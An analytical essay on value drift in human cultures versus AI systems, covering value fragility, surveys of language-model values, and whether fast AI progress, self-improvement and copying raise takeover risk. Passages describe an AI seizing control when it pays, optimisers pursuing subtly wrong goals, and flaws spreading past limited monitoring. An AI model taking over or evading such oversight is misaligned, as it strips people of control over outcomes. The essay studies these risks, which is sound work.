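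If Hanson is right about reversion, cultural change did not remove our forager inclinations. In his account, foragers became farmers some ten thousand years ago, and their descendants were under strong pressure to act like farmers for nearly all the time since. Yet the old inclinations came back within a few generations once the pressure eased. Hanson himself says that our DNA makes forager habits feel more natural. That is a reason to expect human values to change a lot under pressure and then return when it eases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could drift anywhere.

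Hanson expected people to become more forager-like for as long as they grew richer, perhaps ending up in bands that wander through artificial forests while robots look after them. In the long run, though, if competition continued, our descendants would have to adapt to circumstances that suited neither foragers nor farmers. Religion and honour had already pushed farmers into quite unnatural lives, and he thought similar tools could push people further. He suggested, for example, that religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves came along.

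Research on recorded history suggests that values mostly persist, with exceptions. *Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano, 2026), a review of work on the origins of cultural norms, concludes that norms tend to last for remarkably long periods, and that those with deep historical roots are the most resistant to change. Attitudes to cooperation and to sharing wealth adapt more quickly. This counts slightly against the idea that kindness is a fixed part of human nature, although people can change their minds about redistribution without wishing anyone harm.

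### Cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has come to think that cultural selection has broken down. *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road if steering corrects errors faster than bumps and bends create them. Selection steers cultures, and it needs many separate ones, with harsh consequences for those that go wrong.

Three centuries ago, he argues, both existed. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart and changed reluctantly, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that adopted damaging habits. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, a single worldwide elite culture has come to dominate the nations, and cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in under twenty years, so circumstances change quickly, and the people we most admire are activists who change norms for reasons that have little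 to do with survival. Technology and business still improve, because individual firms can try something new and fail. But hardly anyone can change shared norms alone, and these norms change at random or revert to older human inclinations. His main example is falling birth rates.

Survey data fit poorly with the claim about a single culture. Daryani and colleagues report that values around the world have grown further apart over the past four decades. Hanson can reply that he means elites, while the surveys sample everybody, and both claims could be true. But then ordinary people's values still give selection more variety to act on than his argument suggests.

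Hanson's argument about AI depends on growth speeding up enormously, but he now forecasts the opposite. If drift continues, he says, world population and the economy will plausibly peak soon and then decline, and innovation will stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would come to dominate the world within a few centuries. They might well dislike how we live, but they would not be much more powerful than we are, and our farming ancestors would have understood them more easily than they would have understood us. Without AI or something equally dramatic, Hanson's more recent account makes future humans much less frightening than his comparison with AI suggests.

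It also changes his attitude to control. He objected when Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to fix an AI's values in advance, yet he now wants people to show far more respect for "adaptiveness" when they express their deepest values. He wants descendants to exist, though he still doesn't ask them to resemble us, and he thinks a lineage that abandons habits it needs will die out.

### Core and instrumental values

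Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz each debated Hanson on video in 2023. Lantz's summaries of both conversations make the positions clear enough, though he warns readers not to take his sentences as direct quotations.

Grace replied that the values which change are mostly instrumental, meaning people hold them as a means to something else. She said the core values beneath them, such as enjoying one's life, have changed much less. She would happily come to like different foods, but wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoys what she eats. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropologists have found human values extremely varied.

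He also doubted that anybody can tell which values are core. A man who wants both money and admiration might want the money because it brings admiration, or the admiration because it brings money, and he may not know which. Grace accepted this but thought it didn't matter much. She can picture a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows, and she is sure it would lack what she cares about, even if she can't say exactly what that is.

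Hanson's better argument concerns how broadly we describe a value. Someone who loves a song might not mind if it disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. Perhaps they could also accept losing hip hop if people still liked music, or losing music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and difficult and allowed for skill. Hanson could find no principle that says where to stop. This is a serious problem for the claim that core values persist, because a broad enough description makes the claim true of nearly anything. For example, Roman gladiatorial games and a modern chess tournament both satisfy a taste for watching skilled contests, even though the Romans forced people to fight and some of them were killed.

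Grace's claim is testable only if she first names the core values and describes them narrowly enough that they could have disappeared. The survey evidence can't identify them, because parents can give the same answer for different reasons. A parent who no longer says that children should learn obedience may have given up something fundamental, or may have noticed that employers now want initiative.

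She also suggested that human biology might limit which values people can hold, and the return of forager habits is some evidence for that. AI systems don't have human bodies, but they do learn from human writing, so how their values compare with ours needs separate treatment.

### Would the ancients approve?

Mowshowitz focused on what people from the past would think of us. He expected that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, once over the shock, would approve of our longer lives, better health and comfortable houses. He thought they would have more mixed feelings about our values but would endorse most of them on reflection, including the abolition of slavery. He himself would be mostly content with a galaxy settled by people who had the values of China in 2000 BC.

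Hanson thought the visitors would be upset that we don't worship their gods, honour our family lines or defer to our elders, and that we talk back to authority and put romance ahead of family devotion. Mowshowitz replied that most of these customs had kept society orderly and prosperous, and that people could give them up once something else served that purpose. Much ancient worship was a transaction, so a Greek who learned that sacrifices to Apollo brought no benefits might stop making them without regret. Hanson thought this misdescribes how people feel about marriage, war or death. Even if an attitude once served a purpose, people rarely hold it for that purpose. He still thought that argument does little to change values.

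Respect for elders, from Hanson's list, shows how much depends on this. A farmer two thousand years ago might have believed that a grown son must obey his father and support him in old age. If he could see rich countries today, he would learn that most grown sons live apart from their fathers and do as they please.

Perhaps the farmer cared about the duty because old people without sons went hungry. In that case pensions and hospitals will satisfy him, and his core values were never very different from ours. But he may believe that a son owes obedience simply because he is a son, so a father who is well fed but ignored has still been wronged. Then pensions won't satisfy him, and he could learn every relevant fact and still condemn us.

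His verdict may also depend on how the change came about. Suppose people rejected the duty because they concluded that fathers are sometimes wrong and that adult children have their own lives to lead. The farmer can consider that argument, and if it persuades him, he will think we corrected a mistake. Now suppose nobody argued. Sons obeyed because fathers controlled the land, then left when factories offered wages, and each new generation took for granted whatever it had grown up with. In that case, the farmer has no reason to defer to us, because we would have dropped the duty whether or not it was justified.

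He would be wrong to conclude that the duty was justified, however, because his own belief also arose from circumstances, namely his father's control of the land. Circumstances can also free people to act on reasons they already had. A son who depends on his father's fields can't easily call his father unjust until he earns wages of his own. Slavery may be a similar case, and it is an easier one for Mowshowitz, since many ancient people were slaves and presumably needed less persuading that slavery was wrong.

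The cause of a change in values doesn't settle whether the change was good, but it does affect what we should expect from the future. If values change mostly because people find better reasons, we would probably approve of much that our descendants believe once we had learned what they know. If values follow circumstances, nothing keeps them within the range we could approve of. Hanson thinks values follow circumstances, which is why he expects our descendants to be strangers to us. Cohort replacement is compatible with both explanations, because young people may form their views by listening to arguments or by absorbing whatever surrounds them.

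Bringing someone from the ancient world here and asking their opinion would not be enough either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in another of the conversations that Lantz condensed, thought that Plato might find the modern world disorienting at first and ordinary after ten years. But people get used to bad things as well as good ones. Plato's approval would count for more if he could explain what had changed his mind, and if ten years in a much worse society would not have won him over just as easily.

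### From forty years to four thousand

The surveys cover about forty years, in which the world economy doubled two or three times. At the pace Hanson forecasts, that much growth would take ten months, and a long life would see as much as 4,000 years would bring at the surveyed pace. Nobody has measured how values change over anything close to that much growth. Extending the survey trends in a straight line would be a poor way to predict it, since values in six of the forty countries reversed direction within 25 years.

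By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about once every thousand years until a few centuries ago and now doubles roughly every fifteen years. If values change in step with growth, as he believes, 4,000 years at today's pace would change them much more than they have changed since 2000 BC. Mowshowitz's ease with the ancient Chinese is therefore weak evidence about whether he could accept people whose values differed that much from his own.

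In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson predicts that our descendants will become really different from us, and fairly quickly. *The Age of Em* describes one imagined version of them, called ems, which begin as copies of human brains. Hanson recalls that many readers found the ems' lives so terrible that they would rather everything ended than have such descendants. These readers were rejecting minds like their own that had adapted to a world where minds could copy themselves and had to compete with their copies for work.

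## Would AI values differ from ours more than those of future humans?

Ems would begin as copies of human brains, but today's AI systems don't. Many people who accept that our descendants may become strange still expect AI systems to be stranger. Many of them also think a powerful AI could ruin the future even if its values differed only slightly from ours. Either claim could be true without the other.

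### The space of possible minds

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes all possible mind designs as an enormous space. Everyone who has ever lived fits in one tiny dot of it, because we all have the same cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. The term "AI" covers everything outside the dot rather than a single group with its own customs, so there is no general answer to what AIs want. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds.

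Besides brain design, humans share similar genes and bodies, and nearly all of us were raised by older people who taught us how to behave. Someone born in 2300 will probably share all this too, barring drastic genetic engineering, but an AI need not share any of it.

But we can't infer from the size of the space where in it AI systems will land. Nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet library books contain sentences because writers don't pick letters at random, and developers don't pick minds at random either. A reader commenting on *The Design Space of Minds in General*, a 2012 post by MinibearRex, contrasted the practically boundless set of possible AIs with the set that people could invent in the near future. Only the AIs that people might build can hurt anybody, and they could all lie close to the human dot or far from it.

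### Small errors and powerful agents

The claim about slight differences comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits its goals from human morality, reliably and in detail. He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he expects that a future without this inheritance would be dull.

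Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether they were real, and so live in a permanent illusion. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so that nobody was there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, though not that every one would be. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes him making a stronger claim, that if you took an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly.

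The reasoning behind this is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what you want once you optimize hard for it. In Carlsmith's rough reconstruction, two goals can agree in all the situations we are used to, but a very powerful agent can choose from far more situations, most of them unlike any in which we compared the goals. If the goals no longer agree there, we learn nothing about how good an outcome is by our goal from knowing that it is the best possible by the AI's. We should expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone.

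He admits that this isn't conclusive, since somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues try to make the idea precise in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their simplest example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The humans value both trains going straight at 0.9, only the second turning at 0.7, and only the first turning at 0.4. If both turn, they crash, which the humans value at 0. The AI agrees about the three safe outcomes but values the crash at 1.

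Cross and colleagues give a formula for what happens as such an agent becomes more powerful. Take the probability that each outcome had at the start, multiply it by *e* raised to the power *k* times the AI's value for that outcome, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The number *k* stands for the agent's optimising power. Suppose that at the start a crash has a probability of 1% and each of the other outcomes 33%. The formula then gives these results:

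| Optimising power (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Average value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.00 |

At first, making the AI more powerful improves the average outcome on the humans' own scale. The AI gets better at sending both trains straight, which it likes nearly as much as a crash, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the extra crashes. Further increases in power wipe out everything the humans care about, even though the AI's goal never changes.

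Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, however small a limit training places on disagreement with the human goal, some goal within that limit still leads to the worst possible outcome. To construct one, they take the human goal and add a very thin spike of high value at the state humans like least. But they point out that their proof shows only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The spiked goal is unnatural, just as it would be odd for an AI to share all our opinions about trains except that it loves crashes. If training keeps disagreement very low, they expect the most natural goals to serve us well.

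A more ordinary error is to leave something we value out of an AI's goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI whose goal covers only some of the things we value. If its optimisation settles on an outcome, everything left out of the goal ends up at its lowest possible level, because the AI can always use the resources for something it does care about. An AI can also care about all the right things in the wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible without satisfying any customers.

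How much we lose also depends on how our values combine. Suppose there are ten units of resources to divide between friendship and knowledge, and we count a unit of friendship as worth two units of knowledge, while an AI counts them the other way round. We would put everything into friendship and get a value of 20. The AI would put everything into knowledge, which is worth 10 to us, so we would lose half. Now suppose the value of each good grows with the square root of the resources put into it, so each further unit adds less than the last. We would divide the resources eight to two in favour of friendship. The AI would do the reverse, and we would still get 80% of the most we could have had. But if each good is worthless without the other, so we multiply the two amounts, an AI that ignores friendship leaves us with nothing of value.

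Yudkowsky's examples are mostly of this last kind. If nobody is conscious, adding more discoveries doesn't help. His argument is persuasive about a few ingredients on which the worth of everything else depends, but much less so about differences of emphasis. He seems to accept something like this. *In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these. Such aliens could differ from us in many other ways.

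Whether AI systems will lack one of the essential ingredients depends partly on how they learn. Carlsmith quotes Grace's comparison with human faces, which could be called fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet a computer program that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. An AI that learned what people value from many examples might be just as unlikely to overlook boredom. The comparison is less reassuring about very powerful AI, since producing a typical face is a different task from searching every possible image for the one that scores highest.

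### Made for human jobs

Hanson claims that AIs will resemble us because they will fill human roles, and he expects commercial pressure to bring this about. He thinks the organisations that build AIs and the customers who use them will roughly choose the values AIs act on. These groups will see those values in everyday behaviour, test them in unusual situations, and bear most of the losses when something goes wrong. He grants that such AIs would think only roughly like humans, but adds that this is also true of any two humans.

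The way developers make language models also supports him. The models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people explaining what they want, complaining when they don't get it and judging one another's conduct. This training, which an alien or randomly chosen mind would not have had, partly substitutes for the upbringing that humans share.

But customers pay for behaviour, and a waiter can be pleasant to guests he dislikes. This supports Carlsmith's objection that an AI could fit into our economy without sharing our values. Firms will also have less reason to keep their products' values close to ours if AIs eventually do most of the buying as well as most of the work. Carlsmith reads Hanson as expecting even a fiercely competitive future to be varied and interesting and to keep some legacies of the present, but it's unclear whether those would be legacies we care about.

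### What language models say they value

Researchers have begun to measure the values that language models express. In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both the models and the people on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition, stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement), benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (care for everyone and for nature). The ten scores give each model or person a position in a ten-dimensional space, and the distance between two positions measures how much their values differ.

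The typical distance among humans was 0.53. The large commercial models averaged 0.98 from the human mean, while smaller models with freely available weights averaged 0.75. Models varied widely, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.61, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.97 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51. One small Chinese model, at 0.41, was closer to the human mean than people typically are to one another. On a related measure that compares whole populations, most models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. Individual models' answers also varied much less than people's do. About half of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in most detail gave more uniform answers than the population of any country.

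These results support the view that AI values will be further from ours than those of future humans, at least in the near term. Decades of cultural change have mostly moved countries to positions that other countries already held, whereas many of these models are already outside the range of national populations.

Values far from the human average aren't necessarily dangerous, however, since both a saint and a murderer would be far from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked universalism, hedonism and benevolence highest. Most of the large commercial models came closest to a type of person whom Zhang and colleagues call the "Dynamic Challenger", who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About one in ten of the people surveyed were of this type. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies whatever values people present most favourably, so that models end up at a socially approved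 extreme.

The method also limits what a study can find, because Schwartz's ten values describe how humans differ from one another. The scale has no category for an alien goal such as making paperclips. An AI with such a goal would still receive scores for benevolence and tradition, and might look like a slightly unusual person.

A smaller study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), found more resemblance between AI and human values. It compared ten language models with 47 people, using a values questionnaire and scenarios that required a decision. On average, models and people ranked the values in much the same order. The models were again far more alike than the people were. The profiles of any two models correlated at above 0.85, except for Gemini's, which averaged 0.70 with the others. But the values declared on the questionnaire were only weakly related to those behind the decisions, so questionnaire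 results are a poor guide to how an AI would act.

The two studies disagree about the order of values. In the larger one, the average person ranked universalism, power and conformity highest, while most of the large commercial models put stimulation first. The samples are very different, and 47 people can't represent humanity, but differences in method may matter as much. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put World Values Survey questions to models in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results depended on whether a model reasoned before answering and on how the software selected its words. Libovický concluded that such studies can make models look more or less similar to humans than they are. A model can match the average human answer to each question while combining its answers in ways that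 people don't.

People who care a lot about one of Schwartz's values tend to care about certain others and less about opposing ones, so the values can be arranged in a circle. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that language models reproduced this circle when researchers gave them value profiles to adopt. This is somewhat encouraging, because the models have evidently learned how human values fit together. But a con artist can understand people's values without sharing them, so the result doesn't show that the models hold these values.

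AI values may also change faster than human ones. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases in the same family of models had different value profiles. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant always changed its values. It moved Alibaba's Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved early versions of Meta's Llama in a quite different direction. The values of human populations change mostly over decades, as one generation replaces another, while a company can change its model's values in a single release. This makes mistakes easier to correct while the company keeps control of the model, but it also makes good results for this year's models weak evidence about next year's.

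### Are humans just as dangerous to one another?

Carlsmith noticed that the argument from extreme optimisation isn't specific to AI. It applies to any two sets of values that aren't identical, however small the difference, so he applies it to people.

Some people would be happy with a future that repeated the best experience over and over, or one in which people lived blissfully inside an illusion, though Yudkowsky considers both worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and write for the same blogs. But given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and a negative utilitarian would rather have it empty. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure might disagree about which pleasure was best,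 and each would then see the other's universe as a waste. Many people also want good things mostly for themselves and their families, so their aims conflict even without a philosophical disagreement.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route for several stops, so it doesn't matter which train you take. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the region. Similarly, moral systems agree on everyday questions but would lead to very different outcomes if people followed them with unlimited power.

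The usual reply is that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith considers this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It is especially hard for Yudkowsky to rely on, because he argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. On his account, an AI that tried to reconcile its conflicting motives could end up wanting almost anything. But humans also have conflicting motives, and reality won't correct our goals either. We do start out closer to one another than to an AI, but the argument doesn't show how close we would need to be to end up agreeing.

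If any difference in values is fatal, then everyone else is a "paperclipper" to you, meaning an agent whose ideal future you would find as worthless as a universe full of paperclips. You couldn't trust even your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly, so the only safe ruler of the universe would be you as you are now. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky does either. He expects that many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees has to drop or qualify one of the premises that imply otherwise, and should then ask whether the same change makes AI less frightening.

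One possible qualification is that many human wants are limited. A person who has enough food, comfort and status may leave the rest of the galaxy to others. Carlsmith asks why, in that case, developers couldn't give AIs limited wants too.

How much one agent has to fear from another depends more on whether they care about each other than on how many things they disagree about. Suppose Alice loves opera and Bob loves football, and neither can stand the other's favourite. If Alice cares about Bob getting what he wants, a world she arranged would have football in it, so even large differences in taste wouldn't make her dangerous to him. But if she shared all his tastes and cared nothing for him, she might take everything they both wanted for herself. The importance of caring about others fits with Yudkowsky's inclusion of sympathy on his short list.

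Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, made a different objection in a comment beneath Carlsmith's essay. He accepts that he would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to him, but he rejects the stronger claim that every additional powerful agent with different values makes his situation worse. If humans' ultimate values don't overlap, as the essay suggests they may not, that claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, since each new person reduces their share of power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, or among 8 billion humans than among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AIs. He adds that this could change if the AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into our culture or naturally inclined to unite against humans.

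This is a good reply to anyone who thinks different values are enough to make an agent a threat. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who fears that one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, will control everything. Newborn children don't gain that kind of control. Population growth also mostly adds people who have some sympathy for others. If all the new people were clever psychopaths, Barnett might well prefer the smaller population, even though psychopaths share most people's tastes in food and music.

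### Which fears survive

If the slightest difference in values would ruin the future, the problem is more general than AI, as Grace also observed, because humans' values differ from one another too. Anyone willing to trust other humans has to accept that values can differ somewhat without disaster. They can still fear AI, but they need to argue that its values will differ from ours by a lot, or in one of the few respects on which nearly everything else depends.

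It is reasonable to fear that an AI might care about nothing we care about, or that it might have learned thousands of human preferences and still have no concern for anyone's welfare. Having many such AIs instead of one wouldn't necessarily help. Carlsmith imagines a world shared by AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks, and doubts it would be much better than a world of paperclips.

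Fragility has more to do with what an AI would do with the world than with whether it would try to seize it. If seizing control were easy and safe, even an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run future would gain something by taking over. When a takeover is difficult or risky, the difference in values matters more, because an AI that would find a human-run future almost worthless has less to lose by trying than one that would be fairly content with it. The same is true of human groups deciding whether to start a war.

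Future humans could also differ greatly from us, especially if culture changes as rapidly as Hanson forecasts. But the most dangerous difference would be a lack of concern for others. Nearly every human now has this concern, so future humans would have to lose it, whereas an AI has to acquire it. Human writing and commercial pressure may be enough to instil it in an AI, but we can't confirm this from the answers that models give.

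## Does the speed at which power is gained add a separate concern?

Uncertainty about an AI's values would matter less if the AI took three centuries to become powerful. People could watch how it behaved as its influence grew, and successive generations of engineers could change its design. If it became powerful within a year, people would have to rely on what they had learned beforehand. So an AI might be more dangerous than a human generation with equally strange values, just because it gained power faster.

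Speed could matter in four ways. More change would fall within one lifetime, mistakes could do their damage before anyone corrected them, a short lead over rivals could become a large advantage, and older generations would have less chance to shape whatever replaces them. Hanson replies that speed is not specific to AI, since a fast-changing human culture would have the same effects. He is mostly right about the first effect, but the other three also depend on how easily people can copy AI systems and whether those systems can improve themselves.

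### More change in one lifetime

In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson says that the economy could double every year and we would still be adapting. For someone who lives to eighty, that rate compares with his figures for the distant past and the present as follows:

| The economy doubles every | Doublings in an 80-year life | Growth over that life |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.08 | 6% |
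| 15 years | 5.3 | about 40-fold |
| 1 year | 80 | about a trillion trillion-fold |

An economy that doubled every year for eighty years would grow a trillion trillion-fold, which is impossible, so the doubling would have to end long before then. But ten years of doubling would make the economy a thousand times larger, which would take 150 years at today's pace.

Hanson's 2012 point about overlapping generations applies to such a decade. If values change in step with growth, people will live to see changes they hate, which would have come after their deaths if growth were slower. They will also live among stronger neighbours who approve of those changes, whether the neighbours are machines or grandchildren.

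Rapid change can also ruin people whom nobody wishes to harm. Hanson's 2023 essay on reasonable AI fears considers a sudden shift to an economy dominated by AI. He doesn't think this is the most likely scenario, but he thinks it is likely enough to plan for. People who own AIs, or the hardware, energy and land that AIs need, would do well. Almost everybody else would lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. If the same shift took a century, people could save, buy shares and raise their children for different work. Hanson proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs, but it would help only those who bought it in time.

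A wave of cheap and brilliant human workers would push wages down too. But humans take about twenty years to raise, while a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has computers to run the copies, so even this first effect is somewhat worse with AI.

### When mistakes outrun corrections

Suppose a country needs two years to notice a problem, agree on a law and start enforcing it. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it grows by about 10% in the meantime, and the law still fits. If it doubles every year, it is four times as large when the law takes effect. If an AI system's abilities double every month, they grow almost 17 million-fold in that time.

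Hanson's own comparison of a culture to a car supports this worry, because steering that is quick enough for the bends at thirty miles an hour is too slow at three hundred.

Hanson answers that change cannot outrun adaptation for long, because our ability to adapt is one limit on how fast change happens. For example, a factory won't buy machines until its staff have learned to operate them. Lantz reports that when Hanson said this to Mowshowitz, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson replied that he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. But if AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, the economy could adapt well to changes that bewilder humans. The limit Hanson describes therefore protects people only as long as the economy depends on them to keep up.

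Fast-changing humans would cause some of the same trouble, since courts and parliaments would lag behind them too. But their mistakes would spread less uniformly and more slowly, because parents get things wrong in different ways and decades pass before a badly raised generation holds power. Copies of an AI system all share its flaws, so one flaw can appear in a million places on the day of release.

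Copying also helps with correction, because an engineer who finds a flaw can repair every copy at once, which no teacher can do with a generation of pupils. But someone has to find the flaw first, and staff at Anthropic already read only a tiny share of the records that monitoring software flags. AI can help read the rest, but the staff must then decide how far to trust that AI.

Self-improvement makes the problem harder because a flawed system that helps design its successor may pass the flaw on. The shorter the interval between versions, the fewer checks anyone can make. Parents also pass on their faults, but their children spend years among teachers, neighbours and friends who don't share those faults.

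The concern about speed also applies to human minds run as software. Hanson expects people to copy, speed up and improve such minds, which he calls ems. A world of ems could make mistakes at the speed of software, so someone who fears AI for this reason should also fear ems.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If one project is six months ahead of its rival, it is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month. Capability has no natural unit, but it may help to think of the number of skilled engineers each side could employ. A country with 1.4 times as many engineers might win a race to build something but would still have to bargain with everyone else, while a country with 64 times as many might not need to bargain.

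While both projects keep the same pace, the ratio stays fixed. It grows if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research first, and it shrinks if the laggard can copy the leader's work. Copying can help either side. A company with a better AI can run a great many copies of it, but a thief who takes the files gets the whole AI. Most of a human population's advantages lie in its people and institutions, which are much harder to steal.

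An early version of the worry about leads comes from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. The possible gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, so he asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had such a chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

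Hanson thinks such companies hardly ever exist. He agrees with people who worry about AI that change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers. But in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, another Overcoming Bias post, he says he expects this change to be spread across the world rather than concentrated in one system. One project could leap far ahead only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that it came in a few big advances rather than many small ones. According to a large literature on innovation, most of the value of innovation usually comes from small advances. Hanson admits exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but he wrote in 2023 that even unusually rapid progress has rarely been lumpy.

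Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded everything humans knew about the board game Go and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that a single large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations. In most fields of research, a few papers collect a large share of the citations, and the pattern is nearly identical across fields after adjusting for each field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, he argued, its citations should be unusually concentrated. He realised that this test could miss a difference, because the best paper of the year might attract about the same share of citations in every field, whether it was a minor improvement or a revolution.

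A reader of that post raised a more serious problem, which is that small steps in research can add up to a sudden jump in what the finished product can do. Physicists made many small improvements before the first nuclear bomb, and none of them produced an explosion until together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. The comparison is imperfect, because half a bomb is useless, whereas AI systems well short of the best are already useful, and rivals can learn from them. But there could be a threshold for some particular ability, such as doing AI research without human help.

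In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would merge each industry into a monopoly. He says most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large, because being big is efficient only for certain kinds of work. He sees a similar argument in a report by Eric Drexler, who pictures powerful AI as a large collection of narrow services from separate firms, none with enough scope to take over the world. One of Drexler's critics, Rohin Shah, answered that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems assembled from parts, so he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general, as Shah expected, but several companies build them, so Hanson has been right about monopoly so far.

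Hanson puts the probability of foom at much less than 1%, partly because it requires an advance with three rare features. The advance must be very lumpy, improve abilities of nearly every kind, and be kept secret by one project for a long time. If each feature had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, since a method that let an AI improve itself might well be both lumpy and broad. If lumpy advances were always broad, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

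The post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions his confidence. It argues that developers keep taking steps of unknown size, that one of those steps may eventually set off rapid feedback among systems nobody understands, and that there is no reason to be more than 90% sure this would happen at a survivable pace. Hanson objected that his critic offered no alternative to historical trends as a basis for estimating rates. His objection was fair, since "it might be fast" is not an estimate. But the trends describe research by people, who don't become several times quicker from one year to the next. If AI takes over much of the research, we need evidence about how fast AI-assisted research goes, and some now exists.

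In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. So the feedback that Hanson's critics predicted has begun, although mostly with humans in charge and AI assisting them.

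The investigation also bears on secrecy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and METR's estimate of the speed-up relies partly on them. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence about the causes of its progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing this evidence might give others a roadmap for going faster. Foom requires lasting secrecy, and a few months is much shorter than that, but how long a secret has to last depends on the pace of progress, as the six-month example shows.

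A more even race would remove the danger of one AI pulling far ahead, but it would make value drift harder to prevent. Hanson points out that if there were a single leading AI, its designers could in principle prevent value drift everywhere by preventing it in that system. With many systems of similar ability, preventing drift would take strong global governance, which he doesn't expect soon.

### Time to influence what comes next

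Aaronson thinks the rate of change is the key factor. As Lantz paraphrases him, people don't mind if each generation changes by 1%, even though the changes eventually add up to a very different future. They would be much more concerned about an abrupt change, such as an alien invasion or our own species' encounter with an earlier one that we interbred with a little and mostly wiped out. This is partly because they would have far less opportunity to influence whatever was replacing them.

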